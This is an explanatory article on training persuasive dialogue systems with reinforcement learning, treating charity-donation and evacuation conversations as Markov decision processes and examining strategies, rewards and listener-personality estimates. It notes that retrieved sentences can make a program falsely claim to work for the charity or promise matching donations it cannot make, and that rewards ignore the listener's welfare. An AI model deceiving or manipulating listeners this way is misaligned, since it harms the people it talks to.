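# Reinforcement learning over persuasion strategies: dialogue as a finite-horizon Markov decision process

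## What does it mean to treat a persuasive conversation as a decision problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Persuasive dialogue systems are programs that talk with people to change what they believe or do, such as getting them to give to a charity or leave a house in the path of a wildfire. Researchers who combine the two treat a conversation as a short series of decisions. At each turn, the program (the *persuader*) picks a *strategy*, a named type of move such as an appeal to the charity's good record or a request for a particular sum. The person (the *listener*) replies, and the persuader picks again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the picks according to the rewards that follow. The usual mathematical model for such a series is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP.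 Because a conversation has to end, the process has a fixed maximum length, called its *horizon*.

PersuasionForGood is a public collection of 1,017 typed conversations in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) prints one in which the persuader begins by asking whether the listener is interested in protecting children's rights. The listener is, and asks what the persuader has in mind. The persuader names the charity, points to its website and describes Syrian children growing up under the daily threat of violence. The listener sympathises, then asks more guardedly whether the persuader works for the charity. The persuader says no but adds that they plan to donate part of their payment for the task. Only after explaining how the money would reach the charity does the persuader ask the listener to give too. The listener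 offers to match the donation, and after a little more talk they settle on 30 cents each.

Just before the request in this conversation, the *state* is everything the two people have typed so far, plus whatever the persuader has guessed about the listener. The request is the strategy, or *action* in the field's general vocabulary. The listener replies with the offer to match, which creates a new state. The *reward* is the 30 cents, or whatever number a designer assigns to it. Mentioning the website and the Syrian children brought in no money at the time, and any money this earned came several turns later.

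### The model in symbols

In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) write an MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the persuader uses action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action, so the designer has to put anything earlier that matters into the state.

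A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives a strategy, or a probability for each strategy, in every state. To compare two policies one adds up the rewards that each collects over a conversation. That sum is the *return*, and its average over many conversations is the value of the policy. With $H$ decisions, starting from state $s$,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

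The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come late. In a process that never ends, it keeps the sum of rewards finite. A conversation ends, so discounting is unnecessary, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) sets $\gamma = 1$ for finite horizons for this reason. Designers of dialogue systems often use a discount anyway, and its size then matters. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a donation that follows the fifth decision earns 96 percent of its undiscounted reward. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it would earn only 6 percent, and training would favour a persuader that asks for money immediately.

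### Ten turns and 27 strategies

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, put the charity conversation into this form. Their process is $(S, A, f, R, \gamma, T)$, with a horizon of $T = 10$ turns and a discount factor of 0.99. The ten turns include the listener's, so the persuader speaks about five times. The action set holds 27 strategies, among them credibility appeals and logical appeals but also greetings and thanks. The state at the persuader's turn $t$ is

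$$s_t = \left[U_0^{\mathrm{er}}, U_0^{\mathrm{ee}}, \ldots, U_t^{\mathrm{er}}, U_t^{\mathrm{ee}}\right] \oplus \left(\mathbb{I} \cdot p(U_t^{\mathrm{er}}, U_t^{\mathrm{ee}})\right),$$

where $U^{\mathrm{er}}$ and $U^{\mathrm{ee}}$ are the words of persuader and listener, $\oplus$ joins two pieces end to end, and $p$ is an estimate of the listener's personality from the latest exchange. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is a switch, 0 or 1, which let Zeng and colleagues train the same system with and without the personality estimate.

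In place of transition probabilities they write

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \varepsilon_{t+1}),$$

with a noise term $\varepsilon$ that is independent of the state and the action. The two notations are equivalent: $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is simply the probability of drawing a noise value for which $f(s, a, \varepsilon) = s'$. In practice one application of $f$ runs through several steps. The persuader's strategy selects a sentence, usually from a pool that human persuaders typed in PersuasionForGood. A language model playing the listener replies. The system appends both utterances to the transcript and estimates the personality afresh. Most of what $f$ does is bookkeeping, and the uncertainty lies almost entirely in the reply.

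The reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ combines signs of agreement, the size of the donation, and a penalty when the listener's actions don't match what they say.

Choosing among 27 strategies five times gives $27^5$, or about 14 million, possible sequences, even before counting the listener's possible replies. That is too many to test on people. In practice, the learned policy makes fewer choices. When a listener asks a direct question about the charity or how to donate, a fixed template or a database supplies the answer instead. In the simulated conversations that Zeng and colleagues generated for training, the persuader also always opened with one of a few set greetings. A conversation with an inquisitive listener may therefore leave the policy only two or three decisions.

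### Why a single best message is not enough

A much simpler program would find the strategy that works best on average and use it every time. Wang and colleagues tested ten persuasion strategies in the PersuasionForGood data, and only explaining how the donation works had a statistically significant association with giving across all listeners. A program that relied on this result would open every conversation by explaining how to have money deducted from the listener's pay. But Wang and colleagues point out that people who already mean to give are likely to ask how, so the explanation may be a result of their decision rather than a cause. Human persuaders mostly gave this information late in the conversation and appealed to the charity's credibility early.

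The value of a move also depends on how it affects later moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct request succeeds 30 percent of the time with a listener who has heard nothing, and 50 percent of the time after a credibility appeal. The appeal has no reward of its own, so a persuader with one turn left should make the request. With two turns left, it should make the appeal first. Making the request twice would succeed only 37 percent of the time, if the second request won over a tenth of those who refused the first. The best move therefore depends on how many turns remain, so the state must include that number or something that reveals it, such as a full transcript in which the turns can be counted.

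Georgila and Traum (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning of Argumentation Dialogue Policies in Negotiation*, built a simulated listener that shows this in an extreme form. A florist and a grocer share a shop and argue over its temperature. The florist wants it cool for the flowers, and the grocer wants it warm for the customers. One version of the simulated grocer insists on warmth until a counter reaches four, then starts to support a middle temperature. Each argument for a lower temperature adds one to the counter, and each argument for a high one subtracts four. The florist program earns 800 points for a cool shop, 400 for the middle temperature and minus 800 otherwise, and loses 10 points for every action that either side takes. Its first three arguments lose points without changing the grocer's position, so arguing seems wasteful if judged only by its immediate results.

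Trained against this stubborn grocer, the florist program nevertheless learned to keep arguing, and it averaged 399 of a possible 400 points. Georgila and Traum also trained a florist against a more accommodating grocer, who supports the middle temperature from the start. That florist never had to keep arguing during training, and against the stubborn grocer it averaged minus 611 points in conversations that lasted about 40 actions.

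A third grocer would have accepted even a cool shop after four arguments, but the florist trained with this grocer immediately settled for the middle option and missed out on 400 points. Georgila and Traum suspected that the penalty of 10 points per action was the cause. Their own figures make that doubtful as a full explanation, because winning over the stubborn grocer took about 20 actions and a quick settlement took about 10, a difference of about 100 points. Persisting would have scored higher, but training did not find that strategy. A sequential model can represent a delayed reward, but the learning algorithm still has to try the right sequence of actions often enough to learn its value.

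### The listener's mind as a hidden state

The florist's state did not include the grocer's counter. It contained only the temperature the grocer had last supported and a few facts about offers and rejections, so the program could do no better than keep arguing until the grocer's position changed. Real listeners also have internal states that a program can't observe. Two people may both type "that's interesting" when one is ready to give and the other is only being polite, and the same request will then get quite different results.

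A process in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, use this version for a program that urges residents to leave their homes ahead of a wildfire. The hidden state $s_t$ is the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of the risk. It changes in response to what the program writes. The program sees only an observation $o_t$, the resident's words, and must choose on the basis of the history so far,

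$$h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

The reward is 1 if the resident finally agrees to evacuate and 0 if not.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state of the world from the internal state that the program updates with each observation. The two are the same in an MDP. In a POMDP, the program cannot fully observe the state of the world, so it needs a substitute, and the most direct one is the history. If the complete transcript serves as the state, the Markov property holds almost by definition, because the state includes everything said so far. Whatever remains unknown about the listener then appears as variation in the replies, which the noise term accounts for.

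Complete transcripts hardly ever repeat, so a program cannot learn separately what to do after each one and has to compress them. Zeng and colleagues turn the dialogue history into 384 numbers and add 81 more for personality. When training their system, Zhang and colleagues keep a numerical summary of the resident's recent utterances. Anything the compression loses, such as a doubt the listener raised early and never repeated, becomes hidden again.

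An explicit estimate can also stand in for the hidden state. In its exact form this is a *belief*, a probability $b_t(s)$ for each state the listener might be in, which Bayes' rule revises after every reply:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

Suppose half the listeners in a population distrust charities, and that this distrust is stable over a conversation. The persuader asks what the listener thinks of the charity. Of the distrustful listeners, 60 percent reply by asking where the money goes, compared with 20 percent of the others. After that reply, the probability that the listener is distrustful rises from 50 to 75 percent. The persuader's question raised no money, but it may well have changed which move is best, and a sequential model includes that benefit in the question's value.

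The 81 personality numbers in Zeng and colleagues' system are a rougher substitute. They form a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty, so the policy cannot distinguish a well-supported estimate from one based on a single polite sentence.

Researchers can look inside a simulated listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that reads a simulated listener's changing beliefs from the probabilities inside the language model playing the listener. Researchers can't do this with human listeners, so they have to rely on what the available data recorded about them.

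### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,285 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to be persuaders or listeners. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences. Listeners knew only that they would talk about a charity. Each participant had to complete at least ten turns, so the human persuaders had roughly twice as many moves as in Zeng and colleagues' ten-turn process. Persuaders could also use several sentences, and several strategies, in one turn.

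At the end, each participant privately chose how much real money to donate, up to their full payment for the task. Zeng and colleagues give that payment as 2 dollars, but the full reward in the sample conversation is 30 cents, so the rate seems to have varied over the two months of data collection. The average donation was 35 cents. Of the 1,017 listeners, 545 (54 percent) donated, as did 42 percent of the persuaders.

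Before they talked, all participants answered 62 questions: 25 on the Big Five personality traits (such as agreeableness and extroversion), 23 on moral concerns, 10 on personal values and 4 on how they make decisions. Each person's answers were turned into a profile of 23 scores. Afterwards, participants gave their age, income and other background details. These questionnaires are the closest the data comes to measuring the hidden state, but they record stable dispositions rather than what a listener was thinking at a given turn.

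Four research assistants then labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence. They marked the persuader's strategies and the listener's responses, and noted whether the listener agreed to donate and the amount the listener mentioned. What listeners said often differed from what they gave. Of the 236 who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had said. (The paper puts the 88 at 43 percent, but 88 of 236 is 37 percent.) Rewarding a system when the listener says "yes" therefore trains it for a different goal than rewarding it when the listener donates.

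Any collection of this kind records only how a listener responded to the strategy the persuader used, not how the same listener would have responded to another. Zeng and colleagues added 1,000 simulated conversations to their training material partly because the human ones cover too few of the possible paths.

### From booking tables to changing minds

The approach was first developed for dialogue systems that did not need to persuade anyone. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem and showed that, under some assumptions about transitions and costs, it becomes an MDP. Most of the work that followed concerned *slot-filling*, in which a caller wants a flight or a restaurant and the system asks questions until it has the city, date and price range. Williams and Young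 (2007) developed the partially observable version for spoken systems, where speech recognition errors leave the system uncertain about the caller's request. Georgila and Traum then applied reinforcement learning to a negotiation between a florist and a grocer, which was, as far as they knew, its first use for argumentation policies. *Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (Georgila, 2013) extended the method to two agents who must agree on both the food and the day for a party.

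Moving from slot-filling to negotiation and persuasion left the mathematics unchanged but changed the meaning of the reward. Georgila and Traum describe a typical slot-filling reward of 100 points for each slot that the system fills and confirms, minus 5 for each turn it takes. This is a reasonable proxy for what the caller wants, which is to get the right table quickly, so the caller usually benefits when training raises the score. A negotiating or persuading system is rewarded when the other party accepts the system's preferred outcome, so its score can rise while the other party does worse.

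Georgila's party experiment lets us measure this, because both agents had point scores and only one agent's score served as the reward. The learned policy averaged about 214 points when it had strong arguments, which made the simulated opponent yield after three of them, and between 192 and 198 when it had weak arguments, which never moved the opponent. The opponent averaged about 198 points against weak arguments and about 165 against strong ones. Strong arguments therefore raised the policy's score by some 16 to 22 points and lowered the opponent's by 32 to 34. Training had worked correctly, since the reward did not include the opponent's points.

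The two parties' interests are not always so far apart. A resident who refuses to leave a burning town disagrees with the operator but will probably be glad later to have been persuaded. A charity appeal is harder to classify, because the listener gives up money to benefit children elsewhere. In each case the MDP treats the listener as part of the environment, which produces replies with certain probabilities, and the listener's welfare counts only if the designer includes it. The designer can add it to the reward as an extra term. Zeng and colleagues also add a term, a penalty for changes of mind, but they designed it to discourage fickle commitments and retractions, which serves the persuader's goal and does not measure how the listener fares. The designer can instead make the listener's welfare a condition that every acceptable policy must meet. Belomestny and colleagues give the general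 form of this *constrained* MDP, in which the designer maximises the expected return $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_i(\pi) \ge d_i$, where each $J_i$ measures something else the designer cares about and $d_i$ is its minimum acceptable value.

The hidden state also plays a different role in persuasion than in a booking system, where a better estimate of what the caller wants gets the caller a better booking. In persuasion, a better estimate of what the listener fears or values immediately benefits the persuader, and whether the listener also benefits depends on what the designer chose to reward.

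## What does the persuader choose between at each turn?

At each turn, many systems choose a strategy first and then find words for it, because a program learning by trial and error could never try every sentence. A vocabulary of 14,000 words allows about $10^{62}$ strings of 15 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a training run could sample. A list of 27 strategies is short enough for a designer to read in a minute. In 1,000 practice conversations with four free choices each, the persuader tries each strategy about 150 times on average, which is enough to start comparing them.

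### Choosing strategies or choosing words

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) argues for this split using a program that haggles over second-hand goods. Earlier systems had applied reinforcement learning to a neural network that produced words directly, and the output often became ungrammatical or repetitive. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017) explains that the same parameters control both content and wording, so an update that rewards a good deal can also damage the grammar. To prevent this, the 2017 work froze every parameter except those that pick the plan.

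He et al. used three modules. Simple rules convert "How about 150?" into the act *propose(price=150)*. A manager picks the next act from fewer than ten types, and a generator then retrieves a suitable human-written sentence and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. They trained it for a good price, for an equal outcome and even for long conversations, and the language stayed coherent. A designer can also overrule part of the manager's choice. For example, the manager can decide to make an offer while a fixed rule sets the price halfway between the two sides. The designer of a charity persuader could similarly delete guilt from the list of acts, but a program that chooses words directly has no such list to edit.

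Two older systems built on PersuasionForGood did train the wording. *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) started with a language model trained on the human conversations and had it write several candidate sentences for each turn. The reward was highest for the sentence the human persuader had typed, medium for candidates in which a classifier detected a persuasion strategy, and lowest for repetitive or inconsistent candidates. Donations were not part of the reward. The conversation then continued with the human's sentence, whatever the model had written, so training never included a listener's reply to the model.

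Shi and colleagues then had 50 people talk to each version of the system. The version with reinforcement learning used more strategies, and people rated it more persuasive (2.98 against 2.72 out of 5). But 61 percent of the people who talked to it donated, averaging 53 cents, compared with 72 percent and an average of 62 cents for the same system without reinforcement learning. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that putting more strategies into the sentences raises more money.

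Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, rewarded a model for matching both the strategy and the emotion of the human's sentence. The classifiers that judged the match were right 73.2 percent of the time for strategies and 58.13 percent for emotions. Twenty people tried the system, and the donation rate was 68 percent. Samad and colleagues compare this with 61 percent for the earlier system, but that figure comes from the earlier experiment, which had different participants. They also leave out the 72 percent.

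Fluency is a smaller obstacle now. *ToMAP* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that argues for a claim over several turns. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model to write a strategy label and then a sentence that carries it out. Their comparisons suggest that naming a strategy does little by itself. GPT-5.5 won a lasting promise to donate from 45 of 100 simulated listeners when asked simply to persuade, and from 43 when it had to pick a strategy before replying. Any benefit of the label would come from letting a program learn by trying strategies and letting people inspect and restrict them.

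### From a strategy to a sentence

In Zeng and colleagues' system, a chosen strategy goes through several steps before the listener reads anything. The process starts with two classifiers built on DeBERTa, a pretrained language model. One sorts listeners' utterances into 23 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the organisation. The other sorts persuaders' utterances into the 27 strategies. Both are trained on the 300 hand-labelled conversations, and the system also uses machine-made labels for the remaining 717. The classifiers average 68.3 percent accuracy on conversations held out from training.

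The system chooses a strategy at each turn unless the reply comes from a template or database. When generating practice conversations, it samples a strategy at random, subject to an *agenda*, a set of rules about which strategies may follow which. For example, the persuader may propose a donation at most three times, and certain appeals exclude each other. These rules keep the practice conversations plausible, but they prevent the policy from learning from them what effect a fourth request would have. In testing, the system picks the strategy with the highest Q-value, the expected total future reward from using that strategy now and following the policy afterwards.

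The system then searches its pool of human sentences. A sentence encoder turns each candidate $i$, and the recent conversation $c$, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The listener's words and the latest turns count for more in $c$. Taking the most similar candidate every time would produce near-duplicates, so Zeng and colleagues use *Maximal Marginal Relevance*, which subtracts a penalty for resembling a candidate already selected:

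$$\mathrm{MMR}(i) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(i,c) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j), \qquad \lambda = 0.8.$$

Here $S$ is the set of candidates already selected and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two lists that point in the same direction.

Suppose the listener writes that charities waste money and the policy picks a credibility appeal. Candidate A, on how little the charity spends on administration, has a similarity of 0.90 to the conversation, but it closely repeats a sentence already in $S$ (0.95). Candidate B, on the charity's independent auditors, is a little less relevant (0.84) and much less repetitive (0.50). The scores are

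$$\mathrm{MMR}(A) = 0.8(0.90) - 0.2(0.95) = 0.53,$$
$$\mathrm{MMR}(B) = 0.8(0.84) - 0.2(0.50) = 0.572,$$

so the listener reads about the auditors. At $\lambda = 0.8$, relevance counts four times as much as novelty, and A would have needed a lead of more than 0.11 in relevance to win. If no candidate reaches a similarity of 0.8, a language model writes the reply instead. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

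Retrieval gives the program sentences written by people, but the program then repeats whatever the original speaker claimed. In Zeng and colleagues' sample conversation, the program's credibility appeal begins with "Our main task", as if it worked for the charity. PersuasionForGood also contains promises to match the listener's donation, which a program can't keep because it has no money.

### When the wrong strategy gets the credit

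A classifier that is right about two times in three distorts what the policy learns from labelled conversations. Suppose that two strategies, used equally often, lead to donations 60 and 40 percent of the time, and that the classifier mistakes each for the other in 32 percent of cases. Conversations labelled with the better strategy then succeed at a rate of

$$0.68(0.60) + 0.32(0.40) = 0.536,$$

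and those labelled with the worse one at 0.464. A real difference of 20 points has shrunk to about 7. If the errors were spread evenly over all 27 strategies the loss would be milder, about a third of the difference, but classifiers tend to confuse strategies that resemble each other.

Some errors bias the estimate in one direction. Near the end of the same sample conversation, the program asks how much the listener would like to give. The language model playing the listener switches to the persuader's role and asks whether two dollars would "feel comfortable for you today". This reply is labeled as the listener providing a donation amount. A learner that used the label would credit the program's question with a two-dollar pledge that nobody made.

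Wording causes a similar problem even if every label is correct. A policy that chooses only strategies learns the average result of the sentences that the retrieval step picks. Suppose the pool holds two credibility appeals, one that works 60 percent of the time and one that works 20 percent, and the system uses them equally often. The policy then values the strategy at 40 percent and chooses a logical appeal that works 45 percent of the time, even though the better credibility appeal works more often. More training doesn't help, because the policy can't select individual sentences.

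Ma and colleagues address this by splitting the credit. Let $V(x)$ be the expected result in situation $x$, $U(x,k)$ the expected result once the persuader has chosen strategy $k$, and $Q(x,k,u)$ the expected result once it has also settled on sentence $u$. Then

$$Q(x,k,u) - V(x) = \underbrace{U(x,k) - V(x)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{Q(x,k,u) - U(x,k)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

The effect of a strategy can't be separated from the effect of its wording in a single conversation, which contains only one strategy in one wording. Ma and colleagues therefore save the simulated listener's state at certain points, return to it, and try two strategies with two sentences each. Averaging over the two sentences gives a fairer estimate of each strategy's effect, and comparing the sentences shows what the wording contributed.

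Before reinforcement learning, the model won a lasting promise from 42 of 100 simulated listeners. After reinforcement learning, it won 46 if strategy and wording were credited separately, but only 38 if they shared a single estimate. Differences of four listeners in a hundred are weak evidence, but the three versions ranked in the same order on the other two tasks, emotional support and bargaining.

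### Where the list of strategies comes from

Wang and colleagues tested ten strategies that people had identified by reading conversations. This takes skilled labour, and the list may miss strategies that work. In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model build the list from transcripts instead. The model labels each persuader sentence with a strategy and judges from the listener's next reply whether the sentence helped. If it did, the model writes a rule about what to do when a listener says something similar. If not, it writes a rule about what to avoid.

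*METRO* also extracts sequences of strategies. It groups moments from different conversations by the similarity of the preceding text, using 150 groups for PersuasionForGood. For each group, it builds a tree of the strategies that came next. It scores each branch by how those conversations ended and lowers the score if few of them took that branch. During a new conversation, the program finds the tree for the most similar moment and passes five rules and one promising sequence to the language model that writes the reply. *METRO* does not use reinforcement learning, although its strategies could serve as actions for it.

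One tree suggests that the order of strategies may matter a lot. In nine conversations, the persuader asked for an amount right away, and one succeeded. In four others that had reached the same kind of point, the persuader made a credibility appeal, gave information about donating and made an emotional appeal before asking, and all four succeeded. These numbers are tiny, and the success rates for some branches don't agree with those of their sub-branches. The persuaders who waited may also have had friendlier listeners.

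With 200 simulated listeners, *METRO* succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a planner that used reinforcement learning to choose from the ten hand-made strategies. Five volunteers from the research group and its colleagues then held about 60 conversations with each system. *METRO* succeeded in 66.1 percent of them and the planner in 63.3 percent, a difference of about two conversations. Cutting each suggested sequence to its first step lowered *METRO*'s success rate with simulated listeners by one percentage point, so the later steps contributed little.

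A longer list of strategies can make choosing harder. Yang and colleagues tested another planner, a language model prompted to reason before picking a strategy. When it chose from a list of strategies drawn from bargaining conversations, it persuaded 75.5 percent of simulated donors. When they added the charity strategies to the list, its success rate fell to 65.5 percent.

Other designs do not use named moves. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) extracts strategies from conversations without human labels, but represents them as numerical codes, which are harder to inspect or forbid. Zhang and colleagues' wildfire program chooses at each turn among complete personas, each with its own way of persuading.

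### Do strategies predict donations?

All of these systems assume that the choice of strategy affects the outcome. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) tested this on the whole of PersuasionForGood in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* Three language models (Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4) separately labelled all 10,600 persuader turns, using 41 strategies in 11 categories plus nine labels for conversation management, such as greetings. These nine labels covered 44 percent of turns.

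The three models gave a turn the same label only 34.1 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for pairs of models. An expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84, but saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

None of the 11 categories had a significant association with donating after correction for multiple tests. Together, the nine categories common enough to include in a regression gave a pseudo $R^2$ of about 0.015, and the other two models' labels gave 0.011 and 0.016. The measure is

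$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that the regression assigns to the observed outcomes and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the probability from a model that knows only the overall donation rate. In this data, a value of 0.015 means that knowing the categories raises the typical probability assigned to what a listener actually did from 50.1 to 50.7 percent. Adding the listener's sentiment and interest during the conversation raised the figure to 0.082, though a listener who is about to donate will naturally sound interested.

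Individual strategies showed larger differences. Listeners donated in 32.7 percent of the 104 conversations that contained guilt induction, and in 56.0 percent of the rest. With reciprocity, such as an offer to match the donation, the rate was 72.2 percent in 72 conversations, against 52.2 percent elsewhere. The guilt result held with all three models' labels, at 23 to 24 points each time, although the other two found guilt in only about a third as many conversations. The reciprocity difference ranged from 6 to 20 points and was significant with two of the three. (Petrova and colleagues also compare average donations, but their overall mean of $2.17 is far above the 35 cents that Wang and colleagues report and exceeds the two-dollar payment, so the amounts are hard to trust.)

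Neither difference measures the strategy's causal effect. Persuaders probably turned to guilt after a refusal. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9 percent of listeners donated, compared with 15.6 percent when it first appeared late, and only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt. Reciprocity has the opposite problem. Petrova and colleagues quote the example "Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself", which a persuader is unlikely to type before the listener has offered something. Guilt and reciprocity remained significant when the regression included sentiment and interest, but sentiment and interest themselves depend on the persuader's earlier moves, so including them doesn't recover the causal effect.

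### What the weak association means

The simplest explanation is that strategies matter little and people decide mostly based on their own generosity and finances. If so, a policy that chooses strategies can improve results only a little, however well it is trained. The low $R^2$ fits this explanation, but it also fits several others.

A rarely used strategy can have a large effect and still explain little of the variation in donating. Reciprocity appeared in 7 percent of conversations, so even if it caused the entire 20-point difference, it would account for only about 1 percent of that variation. A persuader that used it more often might raise donations substantially.

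The regression also uses only whether a category appeared anywhere in the conversation. It treats an emotional appeal before a request the same as one after a refusal, although a sequential policy is meant to exploit such differences in timing. Appeals to norms and values appeared in 72 percent of conversations, and the average conversation contained more than four strategies. Labelling errors weaken the association further.

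Effects may also cancel out across listeners. For example, a credibility appeal might raise donating from 50 to 70 percent among people who distrust charities and lower it from 50 to 30 percent among an equal number who find it tedious. The average effect would be zero, so the regression would show no effect. But using the appeal only with the distrustful half would raise the overall rate to 60 percent. Persuaders who already adapt to their listeners can also hide effects, since a good argument looks useless if they use it only in the hardest cases.

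An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing the persuader's strategy at random at each turn. Zeng and colleagues already use randomly chosen strategies in their practice conversations, but with a simulated listener. With real people, researchers would also choose at random among several wordings of each strategy, measure the listener's traits beforehand and record real donations afterwards. If timing matters, a strategy's effect will depend on the turn at which it appears. If listeners differ, the effect will depend on their traits. If wording matters most, the wordings of a single strategy will differ in effect more than the strategies do. If none of these differences appears in a large enough sample, strategies probably do matter little.

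The sample would have to be large. By the usual formula, it takes about 770 people to detect a rise in donating from 50 to 60 percent between two strategies. Detecting whether that effect differs by 10 points between two equal groups of listeners takes about four times as many, or three times the size of PersuasionForGood. A smaller first test would keep the sentences and the retrieval system fixed and compare the learned policy with random choice of strategies and with the best fixed sequence. Beating random choice would show that the choice of strategies matters, but the learned policy would have to beat the fixed sequence to show that adapting to the listener adds anything.

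## What can the persuader know about its listener?

A persuader can adapt to its listener only if its state contains information about that listener. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) gives the example of Martha, whose friend wants her to exercise more. Martha has no running shoes, so asking her to go for a run will probably fail today but might work once she has bought some. The missing shoes are part of her *current state*, which events and conversations can change. She may also prefer walking to running whether or not she owns the shoes, and that preference is a *trait*, which changes slowly if at all. The state of an MDP can include both. A persuader can treat a trait as fixed for the whole conversation, but it has to keep checking the current state and may try to change it, for example by telling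 Martha where to buy shoes.

### 465 numbers

At each turn, Zeng and colleagues give their policy 465 numbers. Of these, 384 form an *embedding*, a numerical summary of the dialogue so far, and 81 describe the listener.

These 81 numbers come from 32 facts that PersuasionForGood records about each participant. Twenty-five are continuous measures, such as a score for extroversion, and each gives one number after rescaling. The other seven are categories. A language model turns each category label into 384 numbers, which two further steps compress to eight. The total is $25 + 7 \times 8 = 81$.

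Zeng and colleagues call all 81 numbers personality, but the PersuasionForGood questionnaires produce only 23 psychological scores. At least two of the continuous measures must come from elsewhere, probably from background questions such as age and income. The seven categories probably come from there too. A policy that seems to adapt to personality may be adapting partly to a guess about the listener's age or income.

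In a new conversation there is no questionnaire, so the system has to predict the 81 numbers from what the listener types. A small neural network reads an embedding of the latest exchange (one utterance from each side) and outputs a full profile. After each exchange, a new prediction replaces the old one. The same group had already tried tracking traits during a conversation. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (Zeng, 2024) used the estimates to generate alternative utterances, and *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) treated traits as hidden factors behind the dialogue.

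Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted profile and the participant's real one. The best possible prediction under this rule is an average,

$$\hat{p}_t = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid x_t\,],$$

where $p$ is the real profile and $x_t$ is the latest exchange. In other words, the network learns the average profile of people who take part in exchanges like this one. Almost anyone might type "That's wonderful to hear", so after such a reply the prediction should stay close to the average for all participants.

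The network's output can help the policy in practice, although in principle it adds no information, because the network uses only words already in the transcript. The 384-number summary loses details, and the network has learned from the questionnaires which details tend to go with which traits.

### How well do the predictions match the questionnaires?

Zeng and colleagues compare predicted and real profiles with *canonical correlation analysis*. This method looks for a weighted sum of the predicted numbers and a weighted sum of the real ones that correlate as strongly as possible:

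$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \mathrm{corr}\left(a^{\top}\hat{p},\; b^{\top}p\right).$$

It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The five highest correlations were statistically significant, with p-values near zero. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the predictions capture a "detectable portion" of the shared structure but leave substantial variance unexplained.

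This test is lenient because, with 81 numbers on each side, there are so many possible weightings that the method finds sizeable correlations even in noise. Two sets of 81 random numbers for 1,017 people would typically give a highest correlation of about 0.54. A significance test can allow for this, but it shows only that the match is better than chance. The method also can't detect estimates assigned to the wrong traits. If the network swapped its estimates of extroversion and agreeableness, all the correlations would stay the same. The policy could learn to cope with the swap, but it would mislead a person reading the profile. A more informative test would report, for each trait, how much of the variation among new participants the network predicts.

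Zeng and colleagues also trained their system with and without the 81 numbers, using three versions of the reward, and ran 240 test conversations for each setting. They plotted the cumulative predicted reward. The versions with traits generally ended higher and produced the two highest curves for donations. However, the listeners were simulated, and learned models estimated the rewards, so the curves don't show that anyone gave more money. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward and personality predictors may have carried over into the policy.

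Even if the improvement is real, the traits may not have caused it. The versions with traits received 81 extra numbers about the latest exchange, and any extra detail about what the listener just said might help. A fairer comparison would also give the other versions 81 numbers, made by compressing the same exchange without the questionnaires.

### A trait estimate that changes every turn

In the human conversations, the listener's personality doesn't change over ten turns, so the correct profile is the same at every turn. The estimate can still change with every reply, because it responds to the words the listener uses.

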